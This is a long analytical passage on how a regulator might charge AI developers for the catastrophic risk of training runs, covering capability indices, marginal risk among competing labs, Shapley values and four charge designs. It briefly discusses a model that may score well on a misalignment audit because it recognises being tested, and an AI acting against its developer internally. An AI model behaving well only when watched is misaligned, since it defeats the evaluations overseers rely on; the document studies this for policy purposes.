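How steeply risk rises also depends on other precautions. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.4 percent even with the dangerous capability. The rise over the baseline is 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.2. A regulator using these estimates could defend two charges that differ twelvefold, depending on whether those precautions were in place.

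Work on cyberattacks is at an earlier stage. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. They presented the study as a test of the method and noted that capabilities indicate risk but do not measure it.

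Experiments can replace some of the opinion in risk estimates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps toward a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in success rates is the model's contribution to those steps. Turning that difference into an annual probability still requires estimates of how many people would try, how often they would obtain the materials and how often others would stop them. A model that raised the success rate from 5 to 10 percent would double the risk only if those other numbers stayed the same.

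Test scores can overstate how well AI does practical work, even in software, where measurement is easiest. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. Some of the rise in a capability index may therefore not reflect a greater ability to do harm. Scores can also understate progress, because a benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered can hide a large improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

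The risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes depends on both what it can do and how often it tries. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training, then used an automated audit to score their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. 机器之心 reports that the scores improved with the size and strength of the underlying model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

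Taken at face value, this means that better behaviour offsets some of the added danger of a stronger model. Kaplan treats the evidence as preliminary, and one reason to distrust it is that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises an audit would get a good score without being safer. Because the scores are not probabilities, a 16 percent improvement could also go with a much larger or smaller change in the chance of a serious incident.

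### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding flaws.

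The general index seems to have jumped too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and judged that the scores fit a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. This is one commenter's reading of a chart with few points.

An attacker needs both a flaw and a way to exploit it. In an invented example, attackers know of 100 unrepaired flaws and can exploit 5 percent of them, which gives them 5 working attacks. A model that raises the rate to 20 percent gives them 20. If defenders get the model first and use it to repair 80 of the flaws, attackers can exploit 20 percent of the remaining 20, which gives them 4. The same jump in capability quadruples the number of working attacks in the first case and slightly reduces it in the second.

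The uncertainty about how much better Mythos is at finding flaws therefore affects both attackers and defenders. If it is only a little better, attackers get few new targets, but defenders also get less help clearing existing flaws. A regulator who saw only the jump in its ability to exploit flaws could not tell which effect was larger.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The two systems had similar underlying capability, but access to Mythos was restricted while Fable 5 relied on filters, and an index score would not distinguish their hazards. The Mythos evidence supports charging more for a run that produces a large gain in exploitation ability, but not charging a fixed amount per index point.

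### Capability has no natural unit

A rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index is not necessarily the same gain in capability as a rise from 140 to 150, whereas a 10°C rise is the same amount of warming from any starting temperature. The size of an index point depends on the assumed curve linking capability to test scores. A different S-shaped curve could fit the results about as well and keep the models in mostly the same order, but it would change the distances between them by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others.

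The choice of benchmarks can also affect how fast a capability index rises. Test designers want to tell current models apart, so they write new benchmarks around the abilities that are improving. When many reasoning tests enter an index just as reasoning models appear, the index may rise faster partly because it now contains more tests of what those models do best. The 2024 speed-up that Epoch reported coincided with a wave of such tests.

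METR's time horizon seems a more natural measure because it is in minutes, but the size of an advance still depends on whether it is counted in minutes or doublings. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. The update added 426 minutes, more than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, but only 1.3 doublings, compared with the 8.2 needed to get from a one-minute task to Opus 4.5.

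Measuring time horizons in doublings rather than minutes can reverse a conclusion about how steeply risk rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of catastrophe is 0.10 percent with the first model and 0.15 percent with the second. The table divides these probabilities by the time horizons, measured in minutes and in doublings.

| | Per hour of time horizon | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|
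| Backward average, up to Opus 4.5 | 0.020 percentage points | 0.012 percentage points |
| Added by the step to Opus 4.6 | 0.007 percentage points | 0.039 percentage points |
| Added risk divided by average | 0.34 | 3.2 |

Risk per unit seems to be falling when the unit is an hour, and a flat charge at the average would be about three times too high. If the unit is a doubling, risk per unit seems to be rising, and the same kind of charge would be about three times too low. The update adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, or 0.0005 of L, on either scale.

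This holds for any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. If a new scale doubles the number of points in some range of capability, dP/dF halves there and dF/dC doubles, so their product, the risk per unit of compute, stays the same. But both factors must be measured on the same scale. If a regulator multiplied the capability gained per operation on Anthropic's index by the risk per point from a study using Epoch's, the result would not be the risk per unit of compute.

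How steeply risk rises with capability is undefined until someone chooses a scale for capability, and it depends largely on that choice. A capability index can still help a regulator estimate how much risk a training run would add, by showing that the planned model is likely to be stronger than any before it, or that it resembles models whose effects people have studied.

### Whether human limits make risk rise gradually

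Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Applied to catastrophic risk, this suggests that danger may rise only slowly even when a capability index rises sharply. Someone planning an attack still needs materials, practical skill and time to prepare unnoticed, and institutions can adapt in the meantime.

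Whether such obstacles flatten the curve depends on how they change as models improve. If a model has a 50 percent chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, the whole attack succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. On long tasks, a modest gain in reliability per step can therefore raise the success rate very steeply.

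If the attack also has an eleventh step that no model helps with, such as obtaining a controlled material, and that step succeeds 1 percent of the time, the overall chances of success fall to about 0.001 percent and 0.35 percent. A fixed obstacle like this reduces the risk by the same factor at both levels of capability, here a hundred, so the improvement in the model still multiplies the risk by about 357.

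An obstacle makes risk rise less steeply only if it gets harder to pass as AI capability grows. DNA screening would get harder to pass if suppliers tightened it each time models improved at biology, and software defences would if defenders used each new model before attackers could. The experts' estimate of 0.4 percent with strong safeguards assumes precautions of this kind, so it isn't evidence that risk rises gradually where nobody has taken them.

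Some obstacles to an attack may also disappear suddenly. The need for laboratory skill has long held back would-be attackers because people usually learn it from other people. A model that can troubleshoot experiments as well as a top team removes part of that obstacle. Risk could then stay low for years while models' scores rise, and climb quickly once a model can supply the missing skill.

Slow adoption offers less protection against an AI system that acts on its own, because the danger could begin inside the company that built it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, and that the company was already using it. Hospitals and government offices might take years to change how they work, but a developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. A regulator persuaded by the argument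 about institutions could reasonably assign lower probabilities to attacks that depend on outsiders, but it would be hard to justify doing the same for a model that its developer intends to use first to build the next one.

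## Dividing the risk among several developers

When one company trains a frontier model, others are usually training something similar. The examples so far have mostly estimated the risk of a training run as if the other developers' plans were settled or did not matter. A regulator facing several developers at the same level has to decide how much of the risk to attribute to each.

One way to divide the risk is to measure how much each developer adds, given what the others are already doing. AI policy calls this "marginal risk", which is a second meaning of the term in this report. It is the incremental risk of a run, measured against a baseline that includes rivals' models. Below, a developer's counterfactual share is the probability of catastrophe with that developer minus the probability without it, assuming the others continue.

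### From open models to safety frameworks

The term "marginal risk" spread through the debate about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that recommended judging open models against closed ones or existing technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a procedure. The analyst names a threat, identifies the risk and defences that exist without open models, estimates how much risk an open release would add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. Across seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, they found that past studies mostly had not made this comparison clearly.

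Most of this baseline, such as web search, can't be withdrawn. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends it, but warns that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because users can later weaken a model's safety protections by training it further.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks used their competitors' models as the baseline, explicitly or implicitly. This is a bigger step, since competitors can still change what they do. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

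OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and stay more protective than the other developer. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would qualify.

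Anthropic has changed its position the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, but reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, though it did not lower any existing safeguard.

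Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean arguing that the company's risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on this argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of going ahead, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

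This argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". If competitors would do the same thing whatever Anthropic chose, Anthropic should weigh its counterfactual share. A regulator with authority over all the developers is in a different position because it can change what all of them do.

### Three developers

Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid causing one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the total risk is 99.2 percent. With only two developers, it would be 96 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two. These three contributions sum to 9.6 points, which leaves 89.6 points of the total risk unassigned to any developer.

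| Each developer's chance | Total risk | Counterfactual share of each | Sum of the shares | Sum divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points | 99% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 24.3 points | 90% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points | 43% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 9.6 points | 10% |

A developer's counterfactual share is the amount by which removing that developer would lower the probability of a catastrophe. The shares add up to the probability that exactly one developer would have caused a catastrophe. When two or more would have, removing any one of them would not prevent it, so no developer's share includes that risk. Charges based on these shares therefore recover the full expected damage only if such overlaps are rare, as they are when the risks are small and independent.

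Small risks can still overlap if they have a common cause. Suppose all three developers train to the same unexplored level at once, and there is a 1 percent chance that a fixed threshold lies below it. The total risk is 1 percent, but no single developer adds to it, because the other two would cross the threshold anyway. Real developers use similar methods, so their risks are probably between independent and identical.

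Small risks also accumulate. If ten developers each carry an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is 70 percent. If one developer stopped for the whole year, the chance would still be 66 percent. Williams and colleagues call this kind of build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company judges its own contribution small, perhaps correctly, while the total rises without anyone deciding to raise it.

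### How the right charge can sustain the wrong outcome

Suppose a regulator charges each of the three developers its counterfactual share of the loss, L, and a run is worth 0.10L to its developer and nothing to anyone else.

A developer that trains owes a tax of 0.80L if nobody else is training and 0.16L if one other developer is, so in both cases it stays out. If both of the others are training, it owes only 0.032L and goes ahead. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which no developer trains and one in which all three do. In the second, the developers gain 0.30L in total, the expected damage is 0.992L, and the tax raises 0.096L.

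Starting from three runs, stopping one would reduce expected damage by 0.032 of L but forgo benefits of 0.10 of L, so the charge correctly allows it to proceed. Even stopping two would raise society's net loss slightly, from 0.692 to 0.70 of L. Only stopping all three would reduce the net loss, and a charge set one run at a time cannot bring that about.

*Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* (Baumol and Bradford, 1972) shows that a strong enough externality can create more than one local optimum, meaning an arrangement that any small change makes worse. In the standard example, a little more smoke does hardly any damage in a town where smoke has already driven out the laundries, but the first chimney does a lot of damage in a clean town full of them. A tax equal to marginal damage can keep either town as it is, so determining which town is better off requires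 comparing their total costs and benefits, not just the tax rate.

Anthropic's policy sets out a similar pair of outcomes. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it commits to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors are close behind and lack strong safety measures, that commitment doesn't apply, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

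The trap arises because the charge falls to 0.032 of L, which happens only when the regulator assumes the other two runs will happen. If the three developers ran one after another, any catastrophe showed at once, and the regulator left out runs that had not yet begun, each developer would owe 0.80 of L when its turn came, because the world would have survived the earlier runs. All three would then stay out.

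### Is marginal risk an excuse?

Critics of the policy sense of marginal risk see it as an excuse for conduct that other dangerous fields would not tolerate. A laboratory with a 1 percent monthly chance of starting a pandemic isn't acceptable because a second laboratory is equally careless. (Williams and colleagues mention a partial exception. Biologists sometimes argue that one more laboratory working with a virus adds little if many already have it, but they do so under strict oversight, and a new pathogen is another matter.)

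Critics also call the reasoning uncooperative. A developer that takes everyone else's recklessness as given ignores the possibility of an agreement that nobody will build the dangerous model, and in the three-developer example only such an agreement would help.

A company limited to adding 0.5 percentage points of risk per release can still add a full point through ten releases of 0.1 points each. This is a sound practical objection to a pass-or-fail test, but not to a tax on incremental cost, because splitting a run doesn't change the total incremental cost.

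Even a company that accepts the reasoning will struggle to apply it. It would need to know how capable a competitor's model is and how good that model's safeguards are, and Williams and colleagues point out that companies have trouble establishing either for their own models. Misuse may also rise when a second company relaxes its safeguards, because a terrorist might not know which model is the least protected, might find it hard to switch to that model, or might get further by combining two models than by using either alone. If each company may match the least careful one, that company sets the standard for everyone.

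Defenders have several replies, some stronger than others. One is that overlap can make each developer's share of the total risk much smaller than critics sometimes assume. These critics reason that with three to ten frontier developers, each must account for between a tenth and a third of the total, which would still be far too much. In the 80 percent example, the share is only about a thirty-first. This corrects the arithmetic but does little for the developers' case, because a share that small reflects how high the total risk is.

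Another reply is that nobody would want to go first with an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, including themselves. On this view the developers face a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but cooperation is safe only if the others cooperate too. They would need assurance about one another more than they would need a tax. This seems right but incomplete, because the risk a developer adds to its own life is calculated in the same way as the charge. A developer acting alone raises its own risk of death by 80 percentage points. If the other two are going ahead anyway, it adds only 3.2 points, which may not be enough to stop a developer that can enjoy the profits beforehand.

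The most serious reply is that safety-minded developers claim to reduce the danger, not just to add very little to it. Whether they can be right depends on how the risks combine. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes two possibilities. In one, every developer can cause a disaster independently, as in the examples above, so an extra developer can only add risk unless it changes how the others behave. In the other, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

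Suppose only the winner matters and three developers are equally likely to win. One is careful and would cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time if it won. The other two are careless, and each would cause one 80 percent of the time if it won. The total risk is the average, 60 percent. Without the careful developer it would be 80 percent, so the careful developer's counterfactual share is minus 20 percentage points. Each careless developer's share is plus 10 points, so the three shares sum to zero even though the total risk is 60 percent.

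Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the example assumes that the careful developer's presence doesn't make the others hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if it does. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research, and gains by arriving before its rivals. With two labs, each spends 11 percent. With three, each spends 50 percent, and with four, 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 and then 81 percent. Gan holds the industry's hazard at any given research share constant as labs are added, so the whole increase comes from faster racing.

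Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three labs would spend exactly half their compute on research, so these figures are illustrative rather than measured. They show how a third lab could add 22 points without being any more careless than the first two. Jensen and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different model, in which subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors typically improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces it.

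### Shapley values

Another way to divide the risk is the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting what a group achieves among its members. If the members join one at a time, each changes what the group achieves by some amount. A member's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of joining.

With three developers at 80 percent, the first to join adds 80 points, the second 16 and the third 3.2. Each developer is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its Shapley value is

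(80 + 16 + 3.2) / 3 = 33.07 points.

The three values sum to the full 99.2 points. They always sum to the total, because in any order the changes do.

The rule also handles developers with unequal risks. If one has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and two others have 10 percent each, the total is 59.5 percent. The riskier developer's Shapley value is 45.2 points and the others' are 7.2 points each. The riskier developer's counterfactual share is 40.5 points and the others' are 4.5 points each, which leaves 10 points unassigned.

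Shapley values depend on whether risks overlap. If only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe, the careful developer in the earlier example has a value of minus 10 points and the careless ones have 35 each. A regulator following the rule would pay the careful developer 0.10 of L, which is strange because that developer would pose a 20 percent risk on its own.

Charging each developer its Shapley value removes the trap in the example. Even if all three developers plan to train, each owes 0.331 of L for a run worth 0.10 of L, so all three stay out. For three identical developers, the Shapley value is the average, a third of the total damage. The average is useful here because three runs together are better than none only if each is worth more than that amount.

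But the Shapley charge is wrong if the other developers are beyond the regulator's reach. Suppose two of the developers are in countries that will not cooperate and will train regardless, and a run by the third is worth 0.20 of L and adds only 0.032 of L in expected damage. A Shapley charge of 0.331 of L would stop the run and lose its net benefit of 0.168 of L. A regulator has to consider the whole group's decision for the developers it controls, but the counterfactual share is the better guide for those outside its control, provided their plans wouldn't change in response.

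Gan finds the same dependence on order when dividing the risk between causes instead of companies. In the three-lab model, racing carries a 75 percent risk, and a common limit on research would carry about 6 percent. The gap has two causes: the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. Removing the competition first closes 91 percent of the gap. If the labs first start counting the full hazard, removing the competition closes only 39 percent. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65 percent of the gap to competition, which is the share Shapley's rule gives for two causes.

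Another method, used in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns each catastrophe to the country whose AI causes it first. In one scenario with a 57 percent risk, the leading country accounts for 24 percentage points and the follower for 33. These shares also sum to the total, and calculating them requires only the hazard rates. If the unequal developers above had constant hazard rates over the same period, this method would assign them 45.6, 6.9 and 6.9 points, close to their Shapley values. However, it ignores anything one developer does to speed up another, which is a drawback when setting a tax.

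### When a leader's run moves the others

Developers copy each other's methods, so part of the danger created by a leader's training run may come from another developer's model. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower country starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from what the leader has already discovered.

Nobody has measured that figure. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower about six months behind would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. A follower advancing at a steady pace entirely through its own research would need only six. Needing twice as long implies that much of the follower's speed comes from the leader and fades as the gap closes. The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. In a simplified version with a twelve-month catch-up time, the share of the follower's progress that comes from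 the leader is 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

In the fuller model, copying closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. Suppose the leader's run raises its capability by 0.1 on Gan's index. If the follower's own research is unchanged, its capability will be about 0.027 higher after three months than it would have been without the leader's run, and 0.072 higher after a year. A charge based only on the danger from the leader's own model would leave out this increase. That could be a serious omission if the follower is less careful, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's.

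Spillovers, unlike overlap, can make the shares sum to more than the total risk. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, but only if a leader makes a discovery and a follower with weak security then uses it. Removing either developer eliminates the risk, so each has a counterfactual share of 2 points, and the shares sum to twice the total. As in the two-car crash, charging each developer the full 2 percent of L gives both the right incentive. Charging each its Shapley value of 1 point would make both runs too cheap.

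Spillovers strengthen James Lester's objection to the training-data tax, because the first company to reach a new level makes its imitators' work easier.

They also weaken the claim that others' risks are unavoidable. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race. That probability falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause. The leader's pause therefore achieves nearly all of the reduction, partly because most of the danger comes from its own models and partly because the follower slows down when there is less to copy. The result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

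In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by contrast, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The three labs are equals and keep their discoveries to themselves, so when one slows down, the other two lose nothing they were relying on. Restraint by a company that is well ahead and widely copied should therefore achieve more than restraint by a company in a close race.

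Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Keeping a model from the public reduces the danger from misuse and gives rivals less to study, but it does not by itself stop the company from training stronger models or using them internally. A regulator could therefore reasonably lower the state-hazard part of the charge and leave the step-hazard part unchanged.

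## Setting a charge for a single run

The ideal charge for a training run is the loss multiplied by the difference the run makes to the probability of a catastrophe:

charge = L × (p₁ − p₀).

Here p₁ is the probability of a catastrophe from today onward if the run goes ahead, and p₀ is the probability if it does not. Both are conditional on no catastrophe having happened yet. Because they cover the whole future, their difference includes any risk the run adds by making later runs earlier, more likely or more dangerous.

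The effect on later runs can be large. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a run at month 12 that brought the whole remaining schedule forward by a month would add 0.088 to the cumulative hazard, raising the probability of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points. If L is $1 trillion, the developer would owe $25 billion for this acceleration alone. That value of L, used from here on, is a placeholder to make the arithmetic easy, not a valuation.

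The formula, taken literally, can charge for the same danger twice, though. Suppose a leader's run enables a follower's run that adds one percentage point of risk, or $10 billion of expected damage. If the same regulator charges the follower $10 billion and the follower still wants to train, its run must be worth at least that much, so the leader should owe nothing for having enabled it. If the follower is out of the regulator's reach and pays nothing, the regulator should charge the leader the $10 billion, minus any benefit from the follower's model that it wants to count. If the follower would have trained anyway and the leader's discoveries made its run more dangerous, both should pay, like the two drivers in a collision.

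### Three runs at a flat rate

In the S-curve example, where the probability of catastrophe reaches one half at 100 units of compute, the forward average over 1,000 planned units is almost exactly $1 billion per unit. The table compares a flat charge at that rate with the expected damage from three runs.

| Run | Flat charge | Damage added, seen from the start | Damage added, given no catastrophe before the run |
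|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 units | $10 billion | $6.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 80 to 160 units | $80 billion | $465 billion | $703 billion |
| 500 to 600 units | $100 billion | $3.3 billion | $419 billion |

The flat charge is close enough for the run from 10 to 20 but far too low for the run from 80 to 160. A developer who valued the larger run at $100 billion would pay the $80 billion charge and go ahead, leaving society $365 billion worse off in expectation, even by the lower estimate of the damage.

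For the run from 500 to 600 units, the flat charge is 30 times too high when judged from the start. But a regulator who has reached 500 units and still believes the curve should charge $419 billion.

But a regulator in that position should doubt the curve, under which the world had less than a 1 percent chance of surviving this far. Suppose the regulator initially thought the probability of catastrophe was equally likely to level off at 5 percent or near 100 percent. After the world survived to 500 units, the more dangerous curve would have only a 0.8 percent probability of being right. Averaging over both curves gives a charge of $3.6 billion, nearly all of it from the dangerous one. The charge for a late run can therefore depend more on the probability the regulator assigns to an unlikely theory than on anything about the run.

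### What an assessor has to find out

Before training starts, the assessor has to estimate p₁ and p₀ and the developer has to pay. Mowshowitz points out that tax authorities work far more slowly than AI threats could develop, so a bill that arrives after the end of the financial year would be useless.

The finished model's capability is the hardest thing to estimate. Suppose a run is planned to go from 10 to 20 units, and the model is equally likely to be as capable as today's methods would make it at 15, 20 or 30 units. The charges for those outcomes are $2.4 billion, $6.9 billion and $25.3 billion. They average $11.5 billion, two thirds more than the charge for the middle outcome. An assessor who prices only the expected result will therefore undercharge while the curve is steepening. Kaplan says pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but an assessor would also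 need the developer's plans for reinforcement learning, which that loss does not reflect.

The assessor also needs to know how far the run would go beyond the frontier, which includes models that companies have built but not released. A run that looks like a leap to outsiders may only match a rival's internal model. Rivals' plans matter just as much. In the earlier example of three developers with an 80 percent risk each, the charge for one of them is $800 billion if the other two stay out and $32 billion if both go ahead. A regulator that sees every developer's filings can work out which charge applies, but no single company can.

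Safeguards and planned use determine how dangerous the model is once it exists. Under Gan's parameters, a jump from 0.5 to 0.6 on the capability index, followed by three months of use, adds roughly $140 billion of expected damage, about $56 billion from creating the model and the rest from running it. It would make sense to charge for creation before training and for use each month, so that a developer who withdraws a worrying model stops paying.

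Some of this information may soon be available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The share of research that AI performs would help an assessor estimate how much a run speeds up later ones. Someone would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which none of these measurements provides.

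### Four designs and how developers would respond

A regulator could set a flat rate per operation, a rate that rises with the size of the run, a charge for advancing the frontier, or a charge based on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

The table applies each design to the run from 10 to 20 units. The flat rate is $1 billion per unit. The rising charge is $0.1 billion times the square of the run's size in units. The frontier charge depends on the capability reached and is zero for a run that stays behind the frontier. The safety-case charge starts from the same estimate of danger and falls if the developer shows the danger is lower.

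| Developer's response | Flat rate | Rising with size | Frontier charge | Safety-case charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: amount owed | $10 billion | $10 billion | $6.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Halve the operations needed: saving | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | none | none |
| Split the run in two: saving | none | $5 billion | none | none |
| Let a rival go first: saving | none | none | $6.9 billion | up to $6.9 billion |
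| Halve the danger: saving | none | none | none | $3.5 billion |

**A flat rate per operation** gives developers a strong reason to find better algorithms. If the chips and power for ten units cost $2 billion, an algorithm that halves the operations saves the developer $1 billion without the charge and $6 billion with it. But the developer may then use all ten units anyway. The run would reach the equivalent of 30 units and add $25 billion of expected damage, for the same $10 billion charge.

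The charge also encourages developers to shift work to whatever it doesn't cover. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would lead laboratories to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the time to find better training methods. A charge on pretraining operations would have the same effects. If the charge also covered reinforcement learning, developers would still have a reason to use more compute for answering questions. And if better algorithms have already made small clusters capable of dangerous runs, as backslashN fears, tax inspectors who visited only the largest data centres would miss some of those runs.

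Mowshowitz favours **a rate that rises with run size**, which puts the heaviest charge on the largest runs. Suppose developers pay $1 billion per unit up to 50 units and $5 billion per unit beyond that. If the higher rate applies only to the extra units, a developer stops at 50 when the next unit is worth less than $5 billion. If it applies to the whole run, the 51st unit raises the bill from $50 billion to $255 billion, so hardly anyone will train a run slightly larger than 50, and many will stop exactly there. Yet stopping at 50 units does not make a run safe, since a run of that size starting from 10 adds $177 billion of expected damage. Faivre and Cen call cutoffs based on training compute or parameter counts "brittle" and expect firms to restructure around them.

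A developer could also try to reduce the charge by splitting a run into smaller ones. The tax on training data in Sammet and Wale's *Data Taxation: A Proposal for Slowing Down AGI Progress* blocks the simple version of this. To stop developers from changing one parameter of a trained model and calling it new, the proposal would count a model as new only if its weights started out random or all equal. A reader suggested a harder case, in which the developer trains the components of a large model separately and then combines them. Sammet and Wale doubted that this would work, since a model probably has to be large during training to learn highly complex functions. But under the rising charge in the table, ten separate one-unit components would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, so a developer could still benefit from splitting even if the resulting model were noticeably worse.

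Even if nobody cheated, a run's size would be a poor measure of its danger. A ten-unit run that starts at 80 adds $83 billion of expected damage, twelve times as much as the same run starting at 10.

**A charge for advancing the frontier** corrects this by taking the starting point into account. It also removes the incentive to split runs or use fewer operations, but it gives developers a reason to wait. Suppose the run from 10 to 20 is worth $8 billion to the first developer to do it and $6 billion to the second. The first pays $6.9 billion and keeps $1.1 billion, while the second pays nothing and keeps $6 billion, so each would prefer the other to go first.

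Such a standoff gives safety researchers time, which is valuable in Gan's scenario until the models in use become very dangerous. But the developer with the most to gain from going first will end it, and that developer may not have the best safeguards. Other developers can also follow just behind the frontier without paying, even if their security is poor. A monthly charge for use would apply to them.

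Developers would also have a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. If one token in a hundred contained a Z and the model gave each of those a one-in-a-million chance, its measured loss would rise by about 0.14, which is nearly the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's code. A regulator could catch this trick by looking at the individual predictions, but there will be subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also note, as OpenAI's chief scientist had acknowledged, that loss is hard to compare between laboratories. This is a problem for a frontier charge, because the regulator has to know which laboratory is ahead.

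**A charge based on a safety case** is the only one of the four that gives the developer a financial reason to make the run safer. Suppose a run goes from 10 to 20, and each $1 billion of safety research halves its danger. The first billion saves the developer $3.5 billion in charges and the second saves $1.7 billion. A third would save only $0.9 billion, so the developer spends $2 billion on research and pays a charge of $1.7 billion. The expected damage falls by three quarters.

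The developer also has a financial incentive to be persuasive. Spending $200 million on polishing the argument would be a far better investment than research if it halved the assessor's estimate without changing the model. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a perplexity limit, because perplexity is at least a concrete number. Faivre and Cen similarly worry that if models that do well on safety benchmarks earn tax reductions, firms might pass the tests without much reducing the underlying risk.

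Still, an honest assessor can improve on a flat rate without being very accurate. One whose estimates were wrong by a factor of three would do worse on the run from 10 to 20, but better on the run from 80 to 160, where the flat charge is about six times too low even when seen from the start. The most promising arrangement is probably a default charge based on the distance beyond the frontier and assuming weak safeguards. The regulator would reduce it only for evidence that outside evaluators had checked themselves, so a developer could game the discount but not the default charge.

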